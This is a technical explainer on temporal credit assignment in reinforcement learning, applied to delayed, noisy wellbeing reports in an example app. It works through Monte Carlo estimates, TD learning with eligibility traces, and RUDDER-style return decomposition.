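# Temporal credit assignment for sparse and delayed wellbeing outcomes

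## One late wellbeing report and many earlier actions

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions produced a later outcome. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical feedback (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The problem is mild when each action gets immediate feedback, but it becomes hard when a single number arrives at the end of a long run of actions. A person's long-term wellbeing is close to the worst case because people report it rarely, their answers are noisy, and most of what affects it has nothing to do with the program.

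Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the credit assignment problem in 1961. His example was a game such as chess, which ends in a win or a loss after a very large number of internal decisions. The simplest solution would give each of a million decisions one-millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions contributed more or less independently. He cited a program by R. M. Friedberg that assembled random sequences of 64 instructions for a simulated computer. Whenever a sequence did its task, the program made the individual instructions in it more likely to appear again. On extremely simple tasks, it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding instructions one at a time was unlikely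 to work.

A modern definition comes from Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who describe the task as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Formally, they posit a function $K(c, a, g)$ that takes a context $c$ (what the program knows at the time), an action $a$ and a goal $g$, and returns a number for the action's influence. Credit assignment then means finding parameters $\phi$ for a learned function $\tilde{K}$ such that

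$$\tilde{K}(c, a, g, \phi) = K(c, a, g) \quad \text{for all } c, a, g.$$

The definition leaves open what $K$ should be. The survey lists nine candidates but doesn't choose one, because they involve a trade-off. A measure of causal influence is reliable and holds up when circumstances change, but it is hard to learn from past records. A measure of statistical association is easier to learn but more likely to fail when circumstances change.

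### How researchers measure wellbeing

Researchers mostly measure wellbeing by asking people about it. In momentary mood reports, people say how they feel right now, often several times a day on a phone. Life-satisfaction questions ask people to rate their life as a whole, commonly from 0 to 10. Clinical questionnaires ask about symptoms over a recent period. For example, the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, has nine items about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Each method produces a wellbeing score, a number that is supposed to track how well a person's life is going.

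Momentary feeling and wellbeing need not agree. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for language models optimised for their users' long-term wellbeing, gives the examples of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker who enjoys a cigarette but despises the habit. The paper defines wellbeing by longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and treats momentary feeling as a poor guide to either. On that definition, the outcomes that matter (less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships) may appear days, weeks or longer after an interaction ends.

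Such outcomes are rare in the data because somebody has to go back and ask, and people tire of answering or drop out. They are noisy because the same person may answer differently on a good afternoon and a bad one. They are also confounded. For example, an app that sends more suggestions to people who seem low will collect data in which suggestions go with low wellbeing, whatever effect the suggestions have. Anderson and colleagues name credit assignment as an obstacle to training for wellbeing. They argue that as the horizon grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or perceived helpfulness. This is an argument about incentives and signals, not an experiment, but the basic difficulty is easy to reproduce with numbers.

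### An app that sends one suggestion a day

Suppose that each day for 90 days, an app sends a suggestion with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The suggestion might be to phone a friend or take a walk. Users report their life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, only on day 90. Unknown to the people who run the app, the suggestion on day 10 raises the mean report from 6.0 to 6.2, and no other suggestion has any effect. The standard deviation is 2 both among users who received the day 10 suggestion and among those who did not. How would a given method find day 10?

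Random sending makes this example easier in two ways. It removes the confounding just described, and it takes care of exploration, the search for actions worth trying, which Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish from credit assignment. About half the users receive the day-10 suggestion, so the data already contain the useful experience and only credit assignment remains.

That is still hard. The survey sorts the obstacles into depth, density and breadth, and the app scores differently on each.

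Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, here 80 days. In some problems, the outcome is delayed because the early action needs later ones to complete it, as when a player must pick up a key before opening a door. In the app, the report just comes late, and a method has to ignore the 80 irrelevant decisions in between. Most methods use closeness in time as a guide to influence, so they would tend to give day 89 more credit than day 10.

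Density is how much actions affect the outcome, and a problem can lack it even without any delay. The survey measures it by how much knowing the action changes the predicted distribution of returns. That change is about 0.0018 bits for the day-10 suggestion and exactly zero for the other 89.

Breadth is the number of different histories that lead to the same outcome. There are $2^{90}$ possible sequences of suggestions, about $10^{27}$, and half of them share the higher mean of 6.2. Every sequence in that half includes the suggestion on day 10, so breadth is the smallest of the app's problems. It would dilute credit badly if no single decision were necessary.

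### States, returns and advantages

The table lists the standard reinforcement learning terms for this kind of problem, with each term's usual formula and its meaning in the app. $E_\pi$ denotes an average over what happens when the program follows policy $\pi$.

| Term | Plain meaning | Formula | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The information on which predictions and actions rest | $s_t$ | The day number and the record of suggestions so far |
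| Action | What the program does at step $t$ | $a_t \in \{0, 1\}$ | Withhold (0) or send (1) |
| Policy | The rule for choosing actions | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | 1/2 for each action, every day |
| Reward | The feedback at step $t$ | $r_t$ | 0 on days 1 to 89, the life-satisfaction report on day 90 |
| Trajectory | The full sequence for one period of interaction | $\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, s_{90}, a_{90}, r_{90})$ | One user's 90 days |
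| Return | The sum of rewards from step $t$ onward | $G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{90} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$ | The day-90 report, if $\gamma = 1$ |
| Value | The expected return from a state | $v^\pi(s) = E_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ | 6.1 until the day-10 decision, then 6.2 or 6.0 |
| Advantage | How much better an action is than the policy's average | $A^\pi(s, a) = q^\pi(s, a) - v^\pi(s)$ | +0.1 for sending on day 10, −0.1 for withholding, 0 on all other days |

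In the last row, $q^\pi(s, a)$ is the action value, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. On day 10 it is 6.2 for sending and 6.0 for withholding. Action value and advantage are both among the survey's nine measures of influence, but their values for the same suggestion are quite different. For a user who received the day-10 suggestion, the action value of sending on day 50 is still 6.2, although the day-50 suggestion does nothing. Its advantage is zero, which is a more sensible measure of its credit.

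The discount factor $\gamma$ in the return is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, interprets $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step, and allows $\gamma = 1$ when the length is known beforehand. The app runs for a fixed 90 days, so $\gamma = 1$ is the natural choice. A discount factor that suits a video game can make an effect on wellbeing negligible before any learning starts. Seen from day 10, the true difference of 0.2 points shrinks to 0.09 with $\gamma = 0.99$, and to about 0.00004 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

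The definition of the state matters as much. The theory behind these formulas assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. A state containing only the day number and today's mood would violate this assumption if mood did not reflect the day-10 suggestion. From day 11 on, users with different prospects would look identical, and the value for both groups would be 6.1.

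The Monte Carlo method is the most direct way to estimate values. Once the outcome is known, it averages the returns that followed each state or action. These averages are unbiased and don't depend on other predictions, and their error shrinks with the square root of the number of returns. Strictly, each full history of suggestions is a separate state, and with $10^{27}$ possible histories, no two users are likely to share one by day 90. A practical alternative is to pool users and compare, for each day, the mean report of those who received that day's suggestion with the mean of those who did not. The comparison is fair because the app randomises each day separately. With 1,000 users, each of the 90 differences in means has a standard error of about 0.13. The difference for day 10 should be about 0.2, give or take 0.13. Among the 89 days with useless suggestions, the largest difference in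 either direction will typically be around 0.34, so a Monte Carlo estimate would probably identify the wrong day.

To improve a policy, a program can skip the table of values and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, in the direction that raises the expected return $J$. That direction is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

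The last factor is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more probable, and the bracket before it sets the size and sign of that change. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this family, estimates the expectation from sampled trajectories, so it is also a Monte Carlo method. The term $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the state's value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies the return minus the baseline with the advantage, though a single trajectory gives only a very noisy estimate of the advantage. If the app has a separate parameter for each day and uses 6.1 as its baseline, a report of 9 pushes the policy towards repeating all 90 of that user's coin flips, each with the same force, and a report of 3 pushes it away from all 90. For the day-10 parameter, the average push per user is 0.05 in favour of sending, with a standard deviation of about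 1. For the other days, the average is zero and the standard deviation is the same. Without the baseline the standard deviation would be 3.2, so the baseline greatly reduces the data needed, but it does not help to single out day 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the gradient as "easy to write down, but hard to estimate with low variance".

### Training a policy and learning what does a person good

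In this setting, credit can be used to train the system to choose better actions, or to infer which experiences did a person good and treat that as evidence of what the person values. Training is the less demanding use. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small problem in which the first action alone determines the reward. Any policy that gets the first action right is optimal, even if many of its later actions contribute nothing. Similarly, an app policy that sends a suggestion every day reaches the best possible mean of 6.2, although 89 of its 90 suggestions are useless. If sending suggestions has no downside, a developer who cares only about the average report has no reason to object, but someone who wants to know what helped learns almost nothing from that policy.

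Data from more users can make the estimate of a suggestion's average effect more precise, but they do not reveal its effect on any particular user. Each user supplies one sequence of suggestions and one report, so nobody observes what a user who received the day-10 suggestion would have reported without it. An average gain of 0.2 points could mean that every user gained 0.2, or that one user in ten gained 2 points and the rest gained nothing.

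Even a sound estimate that an action raised one person's score would not establish that she values it. A reminder to see the dentist could raise someone's life satisfaction by day 90 without being something she cares about. The inference is still attractive because approval in the moment is also weak evidence. Anderson and colleagues stress that what people want to hear often differs from what serves them, and later outcomes are at least a different kind of evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the score captures what the person would, on reflection, want from her life.

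Six approaches aim to improve on plain Monte Carlo. Temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces passes predictions backwards through time. Return decomposition divides the final outcome among the steps before it. Hindsight credit assignment estimates how probable an action was, given the outcome that followed. Synthetic returns link past states directly to later rewards. Potential-based reward shaping adds earlier wellbeing measurements as extra reward without changing which policy is best, while surrogate rewards replace the late outcome with such measurements. Advocates of these approaches disagree about how much data the task needs, whether the data can identify causes, how much hidden and changing circumstances matter, and whether a wellbeing score is a suitable target.

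## Temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces

A Monte Carlo estimate has to wait for the day-90 report, but temporal-difference (TD) learning can assign credit earlier by comparing successive predictions of that report. If a program predicts a final report of 6.1 on the morning of day 10 and 6.2 on the morning of day 11, it can credit the 0.1 increase to what happened on day 10. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, contrasted this approach with conventional methods, which assign credit using the difference between predicted and actual outcomes.

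### Learning from changes in the prediction

Let $V(s)$ be the program's current estimate of the value of state $s$. The TD error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the reward just received plus the new (discounted) prediction, minus the old prediction. One-step TD, also called TD(0), corrects the old prediction by a fraction $\alpha$ of this error, the learning rate:

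$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Updating one prediction towards a later one in this way is called bootstrapping.

In the app, rewards are zero before day 90 and $\gamma = 1$, so until the last day the TD error is the change in the prediction. If the predictions are correct, the error on day 10 is +0.1 for users who received the suggestion and −0.1 for the rest, which are the advantages of sending and withholding it. The error is zero on every other day before day 90. The noise in the report (standard deviation 2) affects only the day-90 error, whereas a Monte Carlo method includes that noise in the estimate for each of the 90 suggestions.

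The program still has to learn the correct predictions from the reports, and TD learning needs less data to do this when users with different histories pass through the same informative states. As a variation on the example, suppose that the day-10 suggestion works only by getting people into the habit of seeing friends every week. It raises the share of users with the habit from 40% to 50%, and the habit adds 2 points to the final report, so the average effect is still 0.2. Every user's report helps to estimate the habit's effect, and the program then only needs to measure how much the suggestion changes the share of users who have the habit. With 1,000 users, the estimated effect of the suggestion has a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.13 for the direct comparison of reports, which would need about four times as many users to match that. This advantage depends on the app recording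 the habit and on the suggestion affecting the final report only through the habit.

*TRACE* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that use tools over long tasks, and treats each change in value as the progress made by one step. It identifies the main difficulty as the lack of a reliable value function for half-finished work, so it uses a frozen reference model to score each partial record. A wellbeing app would similarly need a trustworthy forecast, on day 11, of a report due on day 90.

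Still, TD learning has the advantage of needing no separate model of the outcome, because the value function supplies both the predictions and the credit. Sutton proved convergence and optimality for special cases, and claimed that on most real-world prediction problems TD methods need less memory and less peak computation than conventional methods and predict more accurately. *Eligibility traces* (2019), a set of study notes, adds that online updating can improve estimates before an episode ends, spreads computation evenly over time, and works on problems that never end. The last point is useful for wellbeing, because people's lives don't divide naturally into 90-day episodes.

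### Eligibility traces and TD(λ)

One-step TD uses each error to correct a single state. An eligibility trace lets the same error correct many earlier states, by keeping a number $z(s)$ for each state that rises when the program visits the state and fades afterward. At every step, the algorithm TD(λ) updates the traces and then the values:

$$z_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1}(s) + I_t(s), \qquad \Delta V(s) = \alpha\,\delta_t\, z_t(s).$$

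Here $I_t(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is the current state and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta V(s)$ is the change in the estimated value of $s$. All traces decay by the factor $\gamma\lambda$, the current state's trace increases by 1, and every state's estimated value then changes in proportion to its trace. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, only the current state has a trace, and the algorithm reduces to one-step TD.

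This description, in which errors travel back to earlier states, is the backward view. The forward view starts from a state and asks what target its value should move towards. One option is the $n$-step return $G_t^{(n)}$, which adds up $n$ actual rewards and then bootstraps from the prediction at step $t+n$. The λ-return averages these targets over every $n$:

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)} = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}.$$

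The right-hand expression shows why the two views agree. To move $V(s_t)$ towards the λ-return, the program must weight the error from $k$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, which is the fraction of the state's trace that remains after $k$ steps. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) points out that the equivalence assumes the value function and learning rate stay fixed while the updates accumulate. If the program changes its values during the trajectory, the match is only approximate for this simple form of the algorithm.

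With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the errors from day 10 onward telescope:

$$[V(s_{11}) - V(s_{10})] + [V(s_{12}) - V(s_{11})] + \dots + [r_{90} - V(s_{90})] = r_{90} - V(s_{10}).$$

The predictions in between cancel, which leaves the Monte Carlo error. So $\lambda$ controls a trade-off between bias and variance. Near 0, the target depends on the next prediction, which is wrong early in training but carries little noise. At 1, the target depends only on what happened, so it is unbiased but includes all the noise of the remaining 80 days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) recommends intermediate values to balance solution quality, learning speed and variance. It also notes that the weighted sum of errors above is known in recent work as the generalised advantage estimate, which is common in policy-gradient training.

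For an 80-day delay, the balance is hard to strike:

| Discount $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | Trace left after 80 days | Days for the trace to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.45 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0002 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a surprising report moves the value of the day-90 state about 10,000 times as much as that of the day-10 state. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the day-10 state with a trace of 0.45, but every change in the prediction between day 10 and day 90 then also affects that state's value. For a real user, this would include changes caused by a bad week at work, a holiday or a cold.

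Discounting and trace decay do different things, although they look interchangeable in the table. The discount factor changes the quantity that the program estimates, so more data cannot restore the part of the day-10 effect that discounting removes. The trace-decay parameter $\lambda$ changes how the program estimates that quantity. The discount also applies per step, so it shrinks a delayed effect more when the app acts more often. If the app made a decision every hour, 80 days would be 1,920 steps, and $\gamma = 0.99$ would shrink the day-10 effect by a factor of about 200 million.

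### How long a report takes to reach day 10

To see how slowly one-step TD can work, suppose the program stores a separate value for each state in a table. From day 11 on, the state consists of the day number and whether the user received the day-10 suggestion. This makes the program's task easier, because the state already singles out the day-10 suggestion. Every entry starts at 6.1, and the program updates the entries in time order.

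The first recipient's report changes only the entry for day 90. When the second recipient reaches day 89, the program bootstraps from the changed day-90 entry and updates the entry for day 89. The change moves back one more day with each further recipient, so the 80th recipient updates the entry for day 11, and the 81st updates the action value of sending on day 10. Only half of users receive the suggestion, so about 160 people must complete the 90 days before the program learns anything about day 10.

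It also learns very little at that point. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018), which proposes redistributing the final reward among earlier steps instead, proves that the first update to an action $i$ steps before the last one equals the first trajectory's reward times $\alpha^{i+1}$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first recipient's surprise reaches day 10 multiplied by $10^{-81}$. The theorem also covers eligibility traces with $\lambda$ below 1, which multiply a reward by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ over $k$ steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay.

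The proof assumes that all values start at zero, that the only reward comes at the end and that the learning rate is below 1. These assumptions fit the app well enough (starting at 6.1 only shifts the scale). However, the theorem describes the size of the first update. Later updates add up, so a tiny first update doesn't by itself imply that exponentially many are needed. With each new recipient, every entry moves a tenth of the way towards the next day's entry. On average, the day-10 action value gets halfway to its correct value after about 800 recipients, and almost all the way after 1,000. The number of recipients needed therefore grows in proportion to the delay, at roughly ten per day.

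Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept a milder rate, which they call superquadratic, when the learning rate is fixed and the program always passes through the same sequence of states. They make the exponential claim for the general case of random sequences. They also cite an exponential result for a learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th update, which makes each value a plain average of its past targets. In the app example, most of the targets in that average date from before the news arrived, and the delay compounds from each day to the one before it. Getting halfway to the correct value for day 10 would take more than $10^{34}$ recipients, so this learning rate makes an already slow method unusable.

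One way around the delay is to set $\lambda = 1$. An undiscounted trace then never fades, so the theorem no longer applies, but the method again has the full variance of Monte Carlo.

Replay is a better solution because the program can store its trajectories and run through them hundreds of times, so the 800 passes take computer time but don't require more users. But replay doesn't create new reports. With 1,000 users, repeated passes converge to the mean report of those who received the day-10 suggestion and the mean report of those who did not, and the difference between these means still has a standard error of 0.13.

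Replay gets much harder if the developer wants to use old data to evaluate a new policy. To correct for the difference between the policies, the usual method multiplies the trace each day by the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy sends a suggestion every day, this ratio is 2 on days when the app sent one and 0 on days when it did not. The trace from day 10 is therefore still nonzero on day 90 only for someone who received a suggestion on all 80 later days, which has a probability of about $10^{-24}$. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TDC, a corrected version of TD, converges with eligibility traces, and describes its results as the first to handle off-policy algorithms (those that learn about one policy from another's data) with traces.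 But convergence is a guarantee about unlimited data, so it would not help an app with 1,000 users.

The wait disappears entirely if the program predicts the report with a weighted sum instead of a table, using one weight for each day's suggestion. The day-90 state then includes the record of the day-10 suggestion, so the first recipient's report changes the day-10 weight immediately, even with $\lambda = 0$. But the report also changes the weights by the same amount for the 44 or so useless suggestions that this user received, and distinguishing the useful suggestion from those takes as many reports as before. The exponential delay in the app is therefore mostly a result of how the program stores and updates its predictions, while the noise in the reports remains under every version of the method.

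Neural networks also share what they learn across states. Their traces hold one number per network parameter:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + \nabla_w \hat{v}(s_t, w_t),$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the network's prediction and $w$ its parameters. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one-step targets are often highly biased and slow at credit assignment, while traces allow online updates without delay. This makes traces a natural fit for streaming reinforcement learning, in which a program uses each observation once and then discards it. Not having to keep people's mood records is attractive, but a streaming program also gives up replay.

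### Recency and relevance

The usual objection to traces is that they use recency as a stand-in for relevance. This often seems backwards for wellbeing, since someone who starts exercising or makes a new friend may not feel much benefit for weeks. If the typical delay were known, a trace that peaks after that delay and then falls would seem sensible, an idea that Daley and colleagues credit to Harry Klopf's work in 1972.

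Daley and colleagues tested a simple version in which the program updates each state's value using only the TD error from a fixed number of steps later. They found that it can fail even in an easy problem with two states and no rewards, where both correct values are zero. The process stays in the same state with probability 0.4 and otherwise switches, the discount factor is 0.9, and the delay is one step. Unless the two values start equal, they move further and further from zero, because the error one step later usually belongs to the other state. If one value is too high and the other too low, the error that would raise the low value gets added to the high one. At full step size, the expected gap between the two values grows by about 21% per update.

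Daley and colleagues also proved that the estimate converges to the correct values if the weight on later TD errors never increases with time. Any increase puts a negative weight on some $n$-step return, which slows convergence, and a large enough increase can cause divergence.

This is a good argument for using recency to keep TD learning stable, but it doesn't show that recent actions matter more. If values are stored in a table, the state is complete and every state is visited often enough, TD($\lambda$) converges to the correct value for day 10 whatever $\lambda$ is. The bias towards recent states affects how the estimates reach that value. In an app with 1,000 users and one report each, the estimates will probably never converge, so the objection still applies in practice.

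The experiments in the same paper are more encouraging for long delays. Daley and colleagues compared differently shaped traces with the same worst-case rate of convergence on a 19-state random walk, a standard test from Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. At large learning rates, traces that fell in steps and had longer tails beat the usual smooth decay, while traces cut off after 10 or 20 steps did worse, so a long tail seems to matter more than a smooth curve. However, a 19-state walk with clean rewards is a much easier problem than an 80-day delay with noisy reports.

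Other researchers have tried to make traces depend less on a single trajectory or on time alone. Expected traces, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in 2021, replace the record of the states a user passed through with an estimate of the average trace over all the ways of reaching the current state. A prediction error from one user can then update states that only other users visited. Averaging does not undo the decay, though, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, day 10 would still get a weight of at most 0.0001.

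With selective traces, only some earlier steps receive credit from later ones. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models learning mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. It builds on GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to the same question and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. The new method, S-trace, passes extra credit back only to the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, on the theory that the reasoning could have gone another way at those points.

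On a model with 4 billion parameters, S-trace solved 64.7% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks. This was 6.2 percentage points more than plain GRPO and 0.9 points more than the better of two versions with ordinary traces. Choosing the tokens at random gave 61.1%, so the choice of tokens accounts for much of the gain. Ordinary dense traces made training unstable in Mou and colleagues' experiments. The results on an 8-billion-parameter model were more mixed. S-trace had the best average over three benchmarks, 49.2% against 46.6% for GRPO, but on one of them GRPO scored 69.6% and S-trace only 58.6%. Mou and colleagues tested only one family of models, on mathematics alone.

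It isn't clear that any of this would carry over to the app. S-trace uses the model's uncertainty to find promising steps, but the app flips a fair coin every day, so its uncertainty is the same on all 90 days and gives no reason to pick day 10. The objection also assumes that the method favours recent steps, but early tokens can end up with more total credit, because every token starts with the credit for the whole answer and earlier tokens also collect credit from the tokens after them. If the app applied the dense version with a decay of 0.9, each of the first 60 suggestions would get nearly ten times the weight of the last one, and day 10 would get about the same weight as day 50. A selective trace for wellbeing would need independent evidence of which moments were important, such as a large change in the predicted report, and that again requires a good value function.

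## Dividing a final outcome among earlier steps (return decomposition)

Return decomposition first trains a model on complete records to predict each record's final outcome. It then gives each step a reward equal to the change that step made in the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues, whose method RUDDER is the best-known example, argue that this turns reinforcement learning into a regression problem, which deep learning is good at solving. Because the model trains on finished 90-day records, a report on day 90 can inform the prediction for day 10 without the 80 rounds of updates that one-step TD needs.

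In the paper's example, someone who repairs and sells pocket watches must decide whether one brand is worth the trouble. Delivery costs come later and depend partly on things unrelated to the brand, such as the weather. If a model learns from past deliveries how much bad weather costs, the repairer can attribute that cost to the weather and needs fewer sales to estimate what the brand itself costs.

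### Return equivalence and the best redistribution

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. RUDDER redistributes reward so that the new rewards along each trajectory add up to that trajectory's original outcome, which is a stricter condition. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the same policies remain optimal. This argument requires $\gamma = 1$, because with discounting, moving a reward from day 90 to day 10 would change its discounted value.

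Many redistributions satisfy this condition, including one that pays a ninetieth of the report each day. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected sum of later rewards is zero after every state and action:

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k>t} R_k \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\Big] = 0,$$

where $R_k$ is the redistributed reward at step $k$. An action's value is then just its expected immediate reward, which the program can estimate with a simple average. They prove that, for a given policy, this holds exactly when

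$$E[R_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $q^\pi$ is the action value in the original problem. Each payment also includes any luck in how the user got from the last state to this one. On average, that part depends only on the current state, so it cancels when the program compares actions there, and the advantages are the same as in the original problem.

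In the app, the correct prediction moves from 6.1 to 6.2 or 6.0 on day 10, so the payments equal the TD errors described earlier, with the starting prediction added on day 1. Two users might receive these amounts:

| Step | Received the day-10 suggestion, reports 9 | Did not receive it, reports 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (the starting prediction) | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Day 10 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| All other days | 0 | 0 |
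| After day 90 (the residual) | +2.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 |

The residual is the report minus the last prediction, and it keeps the report's noise at the end. If the program subtracts 6.1 on day 1 as a baseline, each user's data moves the day-10 policy parameter towards sending by exactly 0.05. With the raw reports, the changes had the same average but a standard deviation of about 1.

However, the guarantee about optimal policies and the reduction in noise come from different ways of using the payments. If the program adds up all payments from day 10 onward, the first user's total is 0.1 + 2.8 = 2.9. This is her report minus 6.1, the same noisy quantity that Monte Carlo with a baseline uses. The program avoids the noise only if it uses the day-10 payment alone, which is correct only if the predictions are correct. If the predictions are bad, the totals still match the reports, but a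 program that uses single payments could reward the wrong days. Arjona-Medina and colleagues correct for this by using TD learning to estimate the expected later payments, but this reintroduces bootstrapping.

### How RUDDER learns the predictions

RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The full algorithm repeats five steps:

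1. The program collects complete trajectories, with an exploration rule that steers it away from low action values, which suggest that it is stuck.
2. It stores trajectories with unexpected outcomes in a buffer. Those that the LSTM predicts worst come up most often in training.
3. The LSTM learns to predict the final outcome after every step of a trajectory.
4. The program pays each step the difference between consecutive predictions, and adds the residual as an extra payment after the end.
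5. It updates the policy or the action values with these payments. The correct differences depend on the policy, so the LSTM has to keep learning as the policy changes.

An LSTM suits this job because its prediction changes only when its memory changes. A network without memory has to predict the outcome afresh from every state, so each small error would produce a spurious reward. Consecutive LSTM predictions share most of their errors, which cancel in the difference. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered dividing up the prediction with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. They preferred differences between consecutive predictions because both alternatives use information from later in the sequence to credit an earlier step, which tends to add variance.

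Return decomposition still needs reports. The day-10 suggestion accounts for only about 0.25% of the variance in the app's reports, so an LSTM trained on 1,000 users could easily fit noise instead of the suggestion's effect.

Decomposition helps when the record contains other things that affect the report, like the weather in the watch example. Suppose the app also records events such as illnesses and holidays, which the suggestions do not influence, and that these explain three quarters of the variance. A model that learned their effects would halve the unexplained spread, and therefore the standard error of the day-10 estimate, although learning those effects also takes data.

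### When a later state absorbs the credit

A model that predicts well can still credit the wrong step. Suppose the day-10 suggestion gradually improves people's mood, and mood on day 60 is a good predictor of the final report. A network given the whole record could predict the report from day-60 mood without using the suggestion. Day 60 would then get the credit, although the suggestion caused the improvement. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining away problem. It follows from the usual theory's assumption that each state is complete, because the last state alone is then enough to predict the outcome.

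RUDDER addresses this by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of complete states. The derivation assumes that these differences are statistically independent, so later differences carry no information about earlier actions. The network must also predict the outcome at every step. On day 10 it has not yet seen the day-60 mood, so it can improve its prediction only by using the suggestion. If it learns to predict 6.2 on day 10, day 60 receives credit only for what the mood adds to that prediction.

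For wellbeing, the independence assumption is hard to believe. If the suggestion affects mood on day 60, the change in mood from day 59 to day 60 probably depends on the suggestion too. The predictions at every step should help more, but they need enough data to detect the direct link. If day-60 mood explained 25% of the variance in reports, a hundred times as much as the suggestion, a network trained on 1,000 records would probably learn to use mood and miss the suggestion on day 10. A developer could leave mood out of the record, but would then lose a useful predictor. Even a correct division only identifies the steps that changed the prediction, which may not be the steps that caused the outcome.

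### How well RUDDER did in tests

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three artificial problems, each designed to expose a weakness in another method. In the first, a program has to defuse a bomb although running away pays more at once. In the second, called The Choice, only the first action matters, but random events afterward add to or subtract from a reward that arrives at the end. The table gives the average number of episodes that each method needed to learn The Choice, over 100 trials:

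| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with eligibility traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay. At a delay of 35 steps, it learned 13 times as fast as Monte Carlo and 100 times as fast as Q-learning, a TD method that learns action values. When the delay grew by a factor of 3.5, learning time grew by a factor of 4.6 for Monte Carlo and 5.8 for Q-learning. This growth is closer to proportional than to exponential, so it doesn't support Arjona-Medina and colleagues' claim that RUDDER's advantage over Q-learning is exponential in the delay, or their suggestion that the same is true for Monte Carlo.

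The Choice is also unusually well suited to decomposition because the final reward is an exact function of the states the program visited, so a good model can account for all the noise. In the app, nothing in the record accounts for the 2-point spread.

The third problem tested how fast information about a delayed reward travels back to the first two moves in a grid. RUDDER was faster than eligibility traces and several forms of reward shaping. The comparison excluded Monte Carlo because it does not pass information backwards, although the paper says it solves this problem very quickly.

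They then added RUDDER to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. Both versions trained for 200 million frames per game with three random seeds, and RUDDER used the settings the researchers had tuned for PPO alone. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would win at least 29 of 52 games about a quarter of the time, so the final scores are weak evidence that it is better overall. The researchers report considerably higher scores on four games they selected for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. That fits the theory, although four selected games are a small sample. They also warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and that redistribution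 can create spurious rewards.

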